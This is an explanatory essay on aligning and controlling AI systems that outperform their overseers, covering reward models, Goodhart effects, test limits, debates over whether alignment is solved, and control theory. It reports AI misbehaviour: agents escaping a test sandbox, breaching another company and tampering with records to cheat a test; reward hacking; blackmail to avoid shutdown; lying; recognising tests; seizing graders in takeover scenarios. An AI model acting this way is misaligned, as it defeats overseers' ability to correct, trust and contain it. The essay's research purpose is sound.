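# Aligning and controlling AI systems more capable than their overseers: the theory that exists and the theory that is missing

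## What changes when a system outperforms the people who oversee it

Artificial intelligence (AI) alignment is the study of how to give an AI system the aims that people intend it to have. AI control is the study of how to keep such a system within limits and open to correction, whatever its aims turn out to be. Both have so far relied on people who can tell good work from bad. These people check a system's output, mark the mistakes, and retrain the system or switch it off. This is harder when the system outperforms them, because its proofs, programs, plans and advice may be wrong in ways that nobody responsible for it can see. Oversight then has to rely on something other than their judgement.

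In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, wrote in *Science* that people who start a machine that acts too fast for them to interfere had better be sure they gave it the purpose they really want. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design even better machines, and people would not need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote a book on the subject, *Superintelligence* (2014). The Understanding AI article *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* recalled one of its scenarios, in which somebody asks an agent to prove the Riemann Hypothesis and the agent converts the solar system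 into computing hardware to do it. In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team for what it called "superalignment", the alignment of systems much smarter than the people supervising them, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had then secured. The team broke up in May 2024, but the term stayed in use.

### How developers train current models

In pretraining, the first stage of building a large language model, developers have the model predict the next word, or fragment of a word, across an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly after each error. Nobody grades the predictions, so human judgement enters only through the text, most of which people wrote, and through the developers' choice of what to include. The resulting model can continue a fraudulent argument just as fluently as a sound one. Developers then usually train it further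 on examples of good answers so that it responds to requests.

Next, human raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices. It gives each answer a score r and estimates the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of two points means about 88%. Reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The score is a proxy objective, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. If raters regularly miss a certain kind of mistake, the reward model learns not to penalise it, and optimising hard for the score can make the problem worse.

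Since about 2024, developers have added a great deal of reinforcement learning without raters. The model attempts a problem, a program tests the result, and the model earns a reward if the result passes. The program may run software tests on code, or check mathematics against a known answer or with a formal proof checker. People still choose the problems and write the tests, but they no longer look at each attempt. Programs can't grade much other work, such as advice, strategy and most kinds of writing, so developers train models for it using ratings from people, or from other models set up to rate as people would.

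### The capability gap

Whether a system outperforms people depends on which people and which work. The overseer is the person, group or trusted weaker system that judges and corrects an AI system. A superhuman agent is an AI system that pursues goals by its own actions and outperforms its overseers at most of the cognitive work involved. The same model could be a superhuman agent in the accounts office of a small firm and fall well short of that at a national tax authority. A system can outperform its overseers long before it reaches superintelligence, which *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) informally describes as a system more capable than large organisations of humans.

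The capability gap is how far the system exceeds its overseer at the task being judged. It varies by task, and a wide gap need not cause harm if the overseer has a trusted way to check the result. Mathematics is the clearest example, and a large sample has been available to study since October 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a broad set of new results from an unreleased model, each of which took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI gave the model. It reports that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. One 199-page paper concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann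 Hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. Mathematicians had previously ruled out zeros only in a thin, narrowing sliver of the region around that line. The model's paper rules out every zero with real part above 7/8.

Software can check some of these results. For 42% of them, Leech and colleagues report, the release includes a complete proof in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical arguments as code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small core program called the kernel then checks the code for gaps against basic logical axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another. The kernel is far less capable than the model, since it only accepts or rejects steps that something else has found. It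 is still an overseer in the sense above, a trusted weaker system, and whether it accepts a proof doesn't depend on how hard the proof was to find.

People have to check the remaining results by reading them. For an earlier batch, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, staff helped to formalise the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness. The October repository came with a warning that some of the results without a formal proof "could have issues" (quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026). Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction on which the other two relied. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *New Math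 from OpenAI*, notes that the withdrawn papers came from a cluster without Lean proofs. He also argues that the model must be checking its own work rather well, since plenty of mathematicians would love to find mistakes and few have been found. That is reasonable evidence about the famous problems, but weaker evidence about obscure papers, which very few people are equipped to read and fewer still have had time to read.

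Reading is slow even for specialists. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field, found seven relevant, and came across only one with a Lean verification. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found the list of summaries alone overwhelming. Papers in the release also depend on one another. The 62-page solution to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem (whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two further results from the same release that nobody had confirmed, so checking every line of it would not establish whether the theorem is true. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts had worked through the zeta-function proof by 19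 October, which made it an exception among recent AI proofs.

People still have to check part of a Lean proof. The kernel confirms that the code proves the formal statement, but somebody must confirm that this statement is the theorem mathematicians had in mind. Leech and colleagues wrote that, four days after the release, nobody had done this for the collection as a whole. This check is easy for the zeta-function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition. But a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge examined OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid motion, and found that the Lean code does not correspond to the accompanying paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a correct solution, and that OpenAI says its models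 may have come up with two different proofs. If so, Lean has verified a different proof from the one in the paper people have been reading.

### Where capabilities stand in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the full Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. He released it as 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof a day later. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect argument. They also worked from an inert export of the proof in case the original files held malicious code, a precaution that suits any overseer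 who does not fully trust the source of the work.

Alpöge set the direction by choosing a simpler setting to imitate. Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", he wrote in a letter reprinted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. He also said that he was releasing the argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it. No human can read the whole proof, yet confidence in it is about as high as it gets for a new theorem. By contrast, OpenAI is withholding its claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework underlying much of physics, rests on firm mathematical ground. A committee of five physicists is still trying to verify all 1,147 pages.

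AI performance is less even outside mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ranked first on Epoch's general capabilities index in September 2026, leading on mathematics benchmarks but not on software engineering. Genewein and colleagues list other recent feats, including converting a 500,000-line codebase to another programming language in under two weeks and finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with draft patches. A program can test much of the result in these tasks too.

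People disagree about what follows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of AI safety, holds that the methods behind the Riemann proof should carry over to anything with a definite test, including making AI better at making AI. *Understanding AI* allows for the opposite, that models could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. The evidence so far does not show which view is right. It comes mostly from fields with a good test, because without one nobody can say with much confidence how well a model did.

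A model's thirty-year plan for a country's economy would be harder to check than a proof. Experts can agree beforehand on the statement to be proved, but they can't fully specify a good economy, because any list of targets for growth, wages, debt and pollution leaves out things that people would turn out to care about. The plan's steps are forecasts rather than logical deductions, and each depends on how firms, voters and other governments respond to the earlier ones. The results take decades to arrive, by which time much of the outcome can't be reversed, and there is no second copy of the country that followed another plan for comparison. Reviewers can check the arithmetic, look up the sources and search for contradictions, but a bad plan could pass all of these checks. If the model is better at economics than its reviewers, their remaining objections may be right or may be their own errors,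 and they have no equivalent of a proof checker's kernel to determine which.

Most work lies in between. A program can pass every test its programmers thought of and still fail on a case they missed. A clinical trial can show whether a new drug works, but it takes years.

### Alignment and controllability

Alignment means that the system's aims match those it is meant to have. Controllability means that the overseer can bring the system to a desired state or behaviour, whatever the system's aims. Control theory defines controllability exactly for systems that engineers can describe with equations. For deployed AI agents, *Position* (Li, Feng and Sun, 2026) proposes a working definition under which an agent is controllable if explicit signals can reliably interrupt, override, redirect and constrain it while it runs, and if it keeps its ordinary usefulness when nobody sends such a signal. Without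 the last condition, a machine that does nothing would count as perfectly controllable.

A system can have either property without the other. Suppose a city hands its water supply to an AI agent.

| | Controllable | Not controllable |
|---|---|---|
| **Aligned** | The agent wants what the city wants, clean water at a fair price, and it halts when the engineers order it to. | The agent wants the same, but it resets thousands of valves faster than any order from the engineers can take effect. |
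| **Not aligned** | The agent skimps on treatment to lower the energy bill. The engineers notice, halt it and retrain it. | The agent skimps on treatment, and it keeps running from copies on machines that the engineers cannot reach. |

If a city's agent is aligned but beyond control, the city comes to no harm as long as the agent's aims are right, but it has no remedy if somebody stated them badly or the voters change their minds. With a misaligned but controllable agent, the city depends on its engineers to keep the agent under control. For a time in July 2026, a group of agents that OpenAI was testing was neither aligned nor under control. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) reports that they broke out of their closed test environment and breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

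While the capability gap is small, alignment and control can each make up for failures of the other. Engineers who can follow what the agent does will notice a wrong aim and use their controls to correct it. A wide gap weakens both at once. Suppose the agent changes the water treatment in a way no engineer can evaluate. The engineers can still halt the agent, but they have no reason to. They also can't rely on the agent's good record, because a misaligned agent that does well on everything they can check would have the same record as an aligned one.

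## The argument that present methods will not carry over

Many alignment researchers expect today's training methods to fail at some point as systems outgrow their overseers. One of them is Paul Christiano, who helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method that trains models on people's ratings. He now runs the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on alignment theory. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he calls RLHF "extremely difficult to scale" and expects that it will probably break down. The argument for expecting this has four premises:

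1. Training rewards what overseers approve of, which may differ from what they want.
2. As the capability gap grows, approval tracks the quality of the work less and less.
3. The harder developers optimise for approval, the more they select for its errors.
4. Good behaviour in tests does not settle how a system will behave where nobody can undo a failure.

If all four hold, a developer could train a superhuman agent with present methods, see excellent results in every test, and still have little reason to trust it.

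### Training for approval

Human ratings reward an answer for pleasing the rater. As Booth explains in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, this can make chatbots so agreeable that they reinforce a user's delusions. Replacing the raters with a program doesn't remove the problem, because the program rewards any answer that passes its check, however the model produced it. Booth describes an experiment in which the company Goodfire gave models maths puzzles and a file with the answers, and told them not to open the file. Ordinary training rewarded correct answers, and the models learned to open it almost every time.

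The same thing could happen with higher stakes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked with OpenAI's superalignment team, described a hypothetical case in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*. Developers train a model to run a business and make money. Lying and fraud can be profitable, so the model may well learn them unless somebody notices and penalises them.

However, pretraining on human writing shapes a model before approval does. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* notes that in 2019 prominent AI researchers were still debating whether an AI system could ever understand human values. The leading systems then learned by trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero, for example, mastered the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was hard to see how such a system would pick up any idea of honesty or harm. Language models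 get these ideas from text. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher formerly at FAR.AI and Redwood Research, says that pretraining produces something that understands human values "fairly innately". Anthropic relies on this when it trains Claude on a written constitution, since words like "harmless" can guide a model only if it already knows roughly what they mean.

This is a good reply to the old worry that a machine would not know what people want. It is a weaker reply to the worry about reward, because a model can understand honesty and still learn to be dishonest if dishonesty is rewarded. Goodfire's models, for example, did not follow an explicit instruction.

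Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, accepts part of the human-concepts reply. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he lowers his estimate of the chance that pretraining by itself leads to catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%. He worries more about the reinforcement learning that follows. A small amount mostly brings out a persona that the model has already picked up from text, but a large amount, on tasks such as running a company for years, could create an agent with long-term goals of its own. Training on such tasks rewards seeking money and influence, because they help with almost any long-term goal. In early 2024 Hubinger gave this route a 20–25% chance of being catastrophic, and he still considers it the most worrying one.

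Human writing also contains little evidence of how a well-behaved superintelligence would act, because no one has observed one. Hubinger expects this to matter more as models improve. A weak model that plays an AI character draws on fiction. Those characters aren't capable enough to earn high rewards on very hard tasks, so training a stronger model may favour a different character, based on the model's own prediction of how real superintelligent systems behave. That character might behave well, but the human text doesn't guarantee that it will.

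### When approval stops tracking quality

Aschenbrenner gives the example of a system that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has just invented. A rater asked whether the code contains a security backdoor wouldn't know. Aschenbrenner also pointed out that, to get competent ratings, developers had gone within a few years from paying ordinary online workers a few dollars to paying experts on difficult science questions about $100 an hour.

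Researchers disagree about how far this has gone. In November 2025 Hubinger wrote that people could still understand what models were doing by reading the transcripts, although some were so long that it helped to have a model summarise them. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made the same point in *Alignment is not solved* (2026), describing current alignment work as "on easy mode". By July, FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) was listing benchmarks "whose expert graders the models have already overtaken" among the field's problems. The November proof of the Riemann Hypothesis went further, but a kernel could check it, so it shows only that human reading is no longer enough in at least one field, not that approval has failed.

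The usual reply is that checking work is easier than producing it. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take a computer years, but multiplying them together to check them takes almost no time. Aschenbrenner says he needs months or years to write a paper, but only a couple of hours to tell whether someone else's is any good. If this holds generally, overseers could supervise systems somewhat more capable than themselves without any new theory.

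It probably does hold for a while. But Aschenbrenner adds that catching fraud in a paper may take longer than a couple of hours, which is an important exception. Readers usually assume that the author was trying to get things right, so they look for honest mistakes. A system rewarded in training for passing inspection may make mistakes that inspection doesn't catch. He also notes that GPT-2, or even GPT-3, could not reliably detect bad intentions in GPT-4's work, even though checking work is easier than producing it.

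How much easier it is also depends on the kind of mistake. Some mistakes are hard to find but obvious once somebody points to them. If an AI assistant tells a programmer that line 394,894 looks wrong, the programmer can check that line. Proposals such as debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge, try to put as much work as possible into a form where mistakes can be checked this way. Other mistakes, such as an over-optimistic forecast in a thirty-year economic plan, remain disputable after someone has pointed them out. Aschenbrenner expected AI assistance to help a lot with work that is merely long, and less with work that needs ideas the overseer lacks. He compared the second case to judging quantum physics while knowing only Newtonian physics.

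### Goodhart's law and overoptimisation

An unreliable judge does limited damage unless a system is heavily optimised to satisfy it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

A simple model shows how much damage to expect. Suppose a developer has a model write 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest score, where

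score = value + error

Let value and error be independent and normally distributed (a bell curve), each with mean 0 and variance 1. The scores then have variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning answer scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6. For normal variables, the expected value of an answer with score s is

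s × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

With equal variances this is s/2. The winner is therefore worth about 2.3, and the other 2.3 points of its score are error that helped it win. A perfect judge would have chosen an answer worth 3.24.

The error grows as the capability gap widens. The table compares an error that has the same standard deviation as the value with one that has three times that standard deviation.

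| Candidates | Value of the truly best answer | Equal error: winning score | Equal error: winner's value | Triple error: winning score | Triple error: winner's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 10.3 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 1.5 |

In this model the developer selects for error, and the worse the judge, the more inflated the score. But value still rises with each additional candidate. Someone who accepts the third premise and believes that errors are independent and normally distributed should expect disappointing systems rather than dangerous ones.

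The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that huge errors are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose one answer in a thousand has a flaw that raises the judge's score by 10 points or more. A true value above 10 turns up about once in 10²³ answers, so a score well above 10 almost certainly comes from the flaw. Since value and error are independent, such an answer is likely to be about as good as one picked at random. As the developer samples more answers, the winning score keeps rising, but the winner's expected value can rise for a time and then fall back towards zero. If the flaws that raise the score also make the work worse, the expected value can end up below where it started.

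Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they had a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimised a language model against these proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by keeping the best of n answers. The proxy scores went on rising. The gold scores rose at first, levelled off and in many runs fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original, the gold scores fitted two formulas:

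- best of n: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β how quickly errors reduce it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain is lost by d = α/β. Gao and colleagues could locate the peak only because they had the gold scores. A developer with no better measure than the proxy would see only a score that rises steadily.

Developers usually guard against overoptimisation with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that relaxing this penalty leads to ever more useful models if the errors in the reward are light-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward while staying close to the original and being no more useful. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails, which is encouraging for chatbots that write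 answers for a reward model to score.

Agents can do more than write answers, and a wider range of possible behaviour can make a proxy reward easier to exploit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if some change in behaviour raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For example, suppose a robot cleans a kitchen and a bedroom. The owner values each clean room at one point, but the proxy gives two points for the kitchen and one for the bedroom. If the robot can only clean nothing, the kitchen, or both rooms, the proxy ranks these options as the owner does, so it is not hackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can choose how often to clean each room. Going from cleaning each room half the time to cleaning the kitchen 70% of the time and the bedroom 20% raises the expected proxy reward from 1.5 to 1.6 and lowers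 the expected true reward from 1 to 0.9.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is the general case. When a system can mix its behaviours freely, it can exploit any proxy that doesn't rank every behaviour exactly as the true reward does, except in trivial cases where one of the two rewards treats all behaviours as equally good. With a finite list of behaviours, other safe proxies exist. The same proxy may therefore be safe for a system with few options and unsafe for a more capable one. The theorem doesn't show that training will find the bad behaviour, or that the loss will be large.

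A capable enough system can interfere with its own scoring. Thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* notes that for a hard enough task, the best strategy is to take over the grading process. This would be the most extreme kind of heavy-tailed error, since a system that controls the grader can get full marks for anything. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did something similar. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), Christiano said they cheated to get a good mark on a computer security test, including by tampering with records.

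Overoptimisation can also affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. Hubinger reports that some models that found ways to cheat in companies' real training environments went on to misbehave badly in unrelated situations. One remedy, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that the shortcut is allowed, so that taking it doesn't teach the model to break rules in general. Goodfire instead penalises the model when its internal signals indicate cheating. Booth says this sharply reduces the tendency to cheat, but Goodfire has tried it only on models about 1/300th the size of the leading ones.

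Developers can also improve the judge. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models held up better under optimisation, and each generation of models can help grade the next. If the judge improves as fast as the system it judges, the gap between them during training may never become wide. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods of this kind have worked better than he expected.

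The weak point is that models from the same company, or trained on similar data, may share blind spots. A commenter on Leike's post argues that human science corrects itself because independent groups make different mistakes, and that a field relying on one family of models would lose that protection. In the simple model above, if we average the scores of 100 judges whose errors are independent, the top-scoring of 1,000 answers is worth about 3.2, almost as much as a perfect choice. If the errors of each pair of judges have a correlation of 0.5, it is worth only about 2.6, and adding more judges hardly helps. Christiano expects better graders to help for the next few model generations but, according to Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), gives no single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

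### Tests and the first dangerous case

In a series of essays on solving the alignment problem, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes safe inputs, situations in which the system has no real chance of going rogue successfully, from dangerous inputs, in which it does. Developers can test as much as they like on safe inputs, but the system then has to behave well on dangerous inputs on the first critical try, because a serious enough failure there may leave nobody able to correct it.

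More testing of the same kind doesn't close this gap. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it fails less than once in a million cases would therefore take about three million clean tests, and the result would apply only to cases like those tested. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that no finite set of tests can provide comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose system, since the range of situations it may meet has no practical limit. The paper compares this with commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Alignment researchers lack the well-defined failure modes and long accident records that aircraft engineers work from.

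An aeroplane also doesn't behave differently because an inspector is on board. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at telling when they are being tested. In the worst case, called deceptive alignment, a system whose aims differ from the intended ones behaves well because it expects to be tested, so its test results are very weak evidence of what it will do later.

Leike and Garriga-Alonso reply that developers don't have to get everything right the first time. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, and can learn from one model's failures before building the next. "We can fail at it many times and still be OK," Garriga-Alonso writes in a passage that Transformer quotes. He expects no new model to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because new models need a great deal of capital, improve relatively slowly during training, and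 have so far followed a very smooth trend.

Leike has evidence that iteration works on current models. He had been worried by early models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which cheated on coding tests, and OpenAI's o3, which lied often. His team measures progress with automated audits, in which one model sets up a scenario and tries to make the target model misbehave, and a separate model judges the transcript. In one scenario, the target faces shutdown unless it harms people. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on these audits than the Claude models released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, did better still. Simple additions to the training data essentially eliminated one group of failures, including blackmail to avoid shutdown. Anthropic also found and removed a dataset that was making Opus 4.5 more likely to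 recognize when it was being tested. The model then recognized tests less often and was also less misaligned, which is some evidence that the improvement did not come only from models recognizing tests and behaving well on them.

These results are among the best evidence that current alignment methods work. They are weaker evidence about superhuman agents, because iteration depends on people recognising failures when they see them. Developers who adjust training until an audit looks good are also optimising for the audit score, and if the audit's errors are large enough, they may end up with a model that scores well without being aligned. Leike acknowledges the difficulty, writing that once people no longer understand what models are doing, current methods would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust".

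Iteration also needs time. Aschenbrenner's main fear was a rapid intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do AI research, speeding up their own improvement. Developers might go from systems they can supervise to vastly superhuman ones in less than a year, and the first notable failure might already be catastrophic. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends on this not happening.

Hubinger wants researchers to prepare for a stage at which they can't iterate on the real system. They would practise on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately misaligned in a known way, to learn which training methods prevent or remove the misalignment. The final method would then have to work even though nobody could check the result directly. He calls this one-shotting alignment. Researchers can do their trial and error on cases where the answer is known, but they still have to show that those cases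 resemble the real one.

### Is alignment solved? The disagreement in 2026

By early 2026 some researchers were more hopeful than they had been for years. Transformer reports that Garriga-Alonso left his safety job in December because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In January David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) argued in March that models had become better aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

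Even most of the optimists did not call the problem solved. Leike said that he had never been more optimistic, but in the same post he called aligning superintelligence an unsolved problem. He hopes that people need only build a trustworthy model about as good as they are at alignment research, which could then work on the rest. He expects to be able to read and understand that model's work. Aschenbrenner had doubted that such a model would exist, because a system that matches people at the parts of research it is worst at will probably be far better than them at others. The uneven progress of 2026, with mathematics well ahead, fits Aschenbrenner's expectation better.

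Others put more weight on whether people would make the effort to make AI safe. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thought safe systems were possible but said companies would have to make AI "millions of times safer" and would not do so without regulation. Greenblatt has written that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

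By September, public statements were more pessimistic. After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about self-improving AI, Hubinger wrote in support that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". He said the company was not clearly on track to solve it, although he believed it was trying its best, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (Singh, 2026) quotes him alongside OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Hubinger still held his view of current models, which he had called "pretty well aligned" ten months earlier. He was worried about systems that don't exist yet and how soon they might arrive.

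Christiano gave the most detailed warning in his Hinton Lectures, three public talks in Toronto from 9 to 11 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. By this he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and people would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the US military. He thought the chance would be about 50% if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hoped for much better, but considered the risk exceptionally high even with realistic government responses. In the introduction to the published lectures, the host Rob Wiblin summarises the case as being that training produces models that aim for high scores, penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly, and none of the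 available fixes is dependable yet.

Infobae notes that in September Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. In November he told Patel that the one-year risk of a takeover was closer to 10% than to 1%. The two estimates may not cover exactly the same events. But he says he changed his mind about how quickly things could move because of the autumn's results in mathematics and computer science and new reports about the speed of progress at Anthropic. He also said that he had no quantitative model and that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae cites Gizmodo's observation that some safety organisations raise money and benefit from a sense of urgency, though Gizmodo thought it cynical to stop there.

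Thezvi largely shares Christiano's concern but lists several ways his takeover scenario could end better. For example, a system that has seized control of its own grading might want nothing beyond the reward, or people might notice in time. Christiano's forecast of how fast AI will advance matters more for the argument about iteration. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence arrives within a year if developers don't slow down. Developers would then have time for only a few rounds of trial and error, and he wants them to slow down before they need those rounds.

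## What controllability means in control theory and cybernetics

Control theory is the mathematics of steering a system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by choosing its inputs. Cybernetics, which Wiener founded, studies similar problems in animals and organisations as well as machines. Both fields have exact results on what a controller needs, and people often cite them in arguments about whether a weaker overseer could control a superhuman agent. The results are correct, but they depend on assumptions that such an agent might not satisfy.

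### Steering and observing a system

Around 1960 the engineer Rudolf Kalman worked out when a controller can steer a linear system, one that changes by the rule

x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k)

Here x(k) is a list of n numbers describing the system at step k, and u(k) is the controller's input. The matrix A describes how the system changes on its own, and B describes how the input affects it. The system is controllable if, from any state, some sequence of inputs takes it to any other state. Kalman's rank condition is that this holds exactly when the matrix

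[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

has rank n, meaning that its columns include n independent directions. The latest input moves the state along B. The input before that has passed through A once, so it moves the state along AB, and so on.

Take a cart on a track, with a controller who can push it:

- position(k+1) = position(k) + velocity(k)
- velocity(k+1) = velocity(k) + u(k)

Here B = (0, 1) and AB = (1, 1). These vectors are independent, so the rank is 2 and the controller can bring the cart to any position at any velocity. To move the cart from rest at 0 to rest at 10, the controller pushes with 10 and then with −10.

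Now take two rooms that share one heating dial. Each loses half its extra warmth every hour:

- a(k+1) = 0.5a(k) + u(k)
- b(k+1) = 0.5b(k) + u(k)

Here B = (1, 1) and AB = (0.5, 0.5), which point the same way, so the rank is 1. The temperature difference between the rooms halves every hour, whatever the dial setting. If the rooms start equally warm, nobody can make one warmer than the other. This lack of control does little harm because any difference dies away. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.5, any difference would grow by 20% at each step and the controller could not stop it.

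Choosing the right inputs also requires knowing the system's state. Suppose a sensor reports y(k) = Cx(k). The system is observable if a record of the inputs and sensor readings determines the state, which holds exactly when C, CA, …, CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked as rows, have rank n. If the cart has a position sensor, two readings in a row also give its velocity. If it has only a speedometer, C = (0, 1) and CA = (0, 1), so the rank is 1, and the cart's position can't be determined unless its starting position is known. The cart is still controllable, because there are pushes that would bring it to any chosen state, but identifying them requires knowing its position.

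An overseer who can retrain an AI system, but can't tell whether its aims are wrong, is in the same position.

Neither condition depends on how intelligent the system is. A very clever system that followed a known linear rule would be as easy to steer as the cart, but nobody has such a rule for a modern AI system.

### Controllability of language models

Language models are far from linear, but researchers can still study which outputs a user can get from them. *Taming AI Bots* (2023) calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some prompt makes the model produce it almost surely within a limited number of steps. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) used automated searches to find short prompts that force a chosen output from models such as Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. Sometimes four added tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to make a very unlikely next token the most likely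 one. So a user may still be able to prompt a model to produce an output it rarely gives. Longer prompts extend the range of reachable outputs. According to *When control meets large language models* (2026), the mathematical bound on what a self-attention layer, a basic component of these models, can reach grows in proportion to the number of control tokens.

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) measured controllability by sampling. In one experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a formality between 0 and 1. Another model scored the result, and the user then had up to four more turns to say whether the story was too formal or too casual, giving both the requested score and the actual one. A model passed if the user could reach every level of formality, to within 0.1, from at least 90% of conversation openings. None of the three small models passed when the user gave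 no examples. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B passed by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. The models also tended to overshoot despite the feedback.

Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were more controllable. Even the largest missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for choosing at random. This is some evidence against the idea that capability by itself makes a system harder to control. But these models were small by current standards, and writing a story at a requested level of formality is not a task that a model would be expected to resist.

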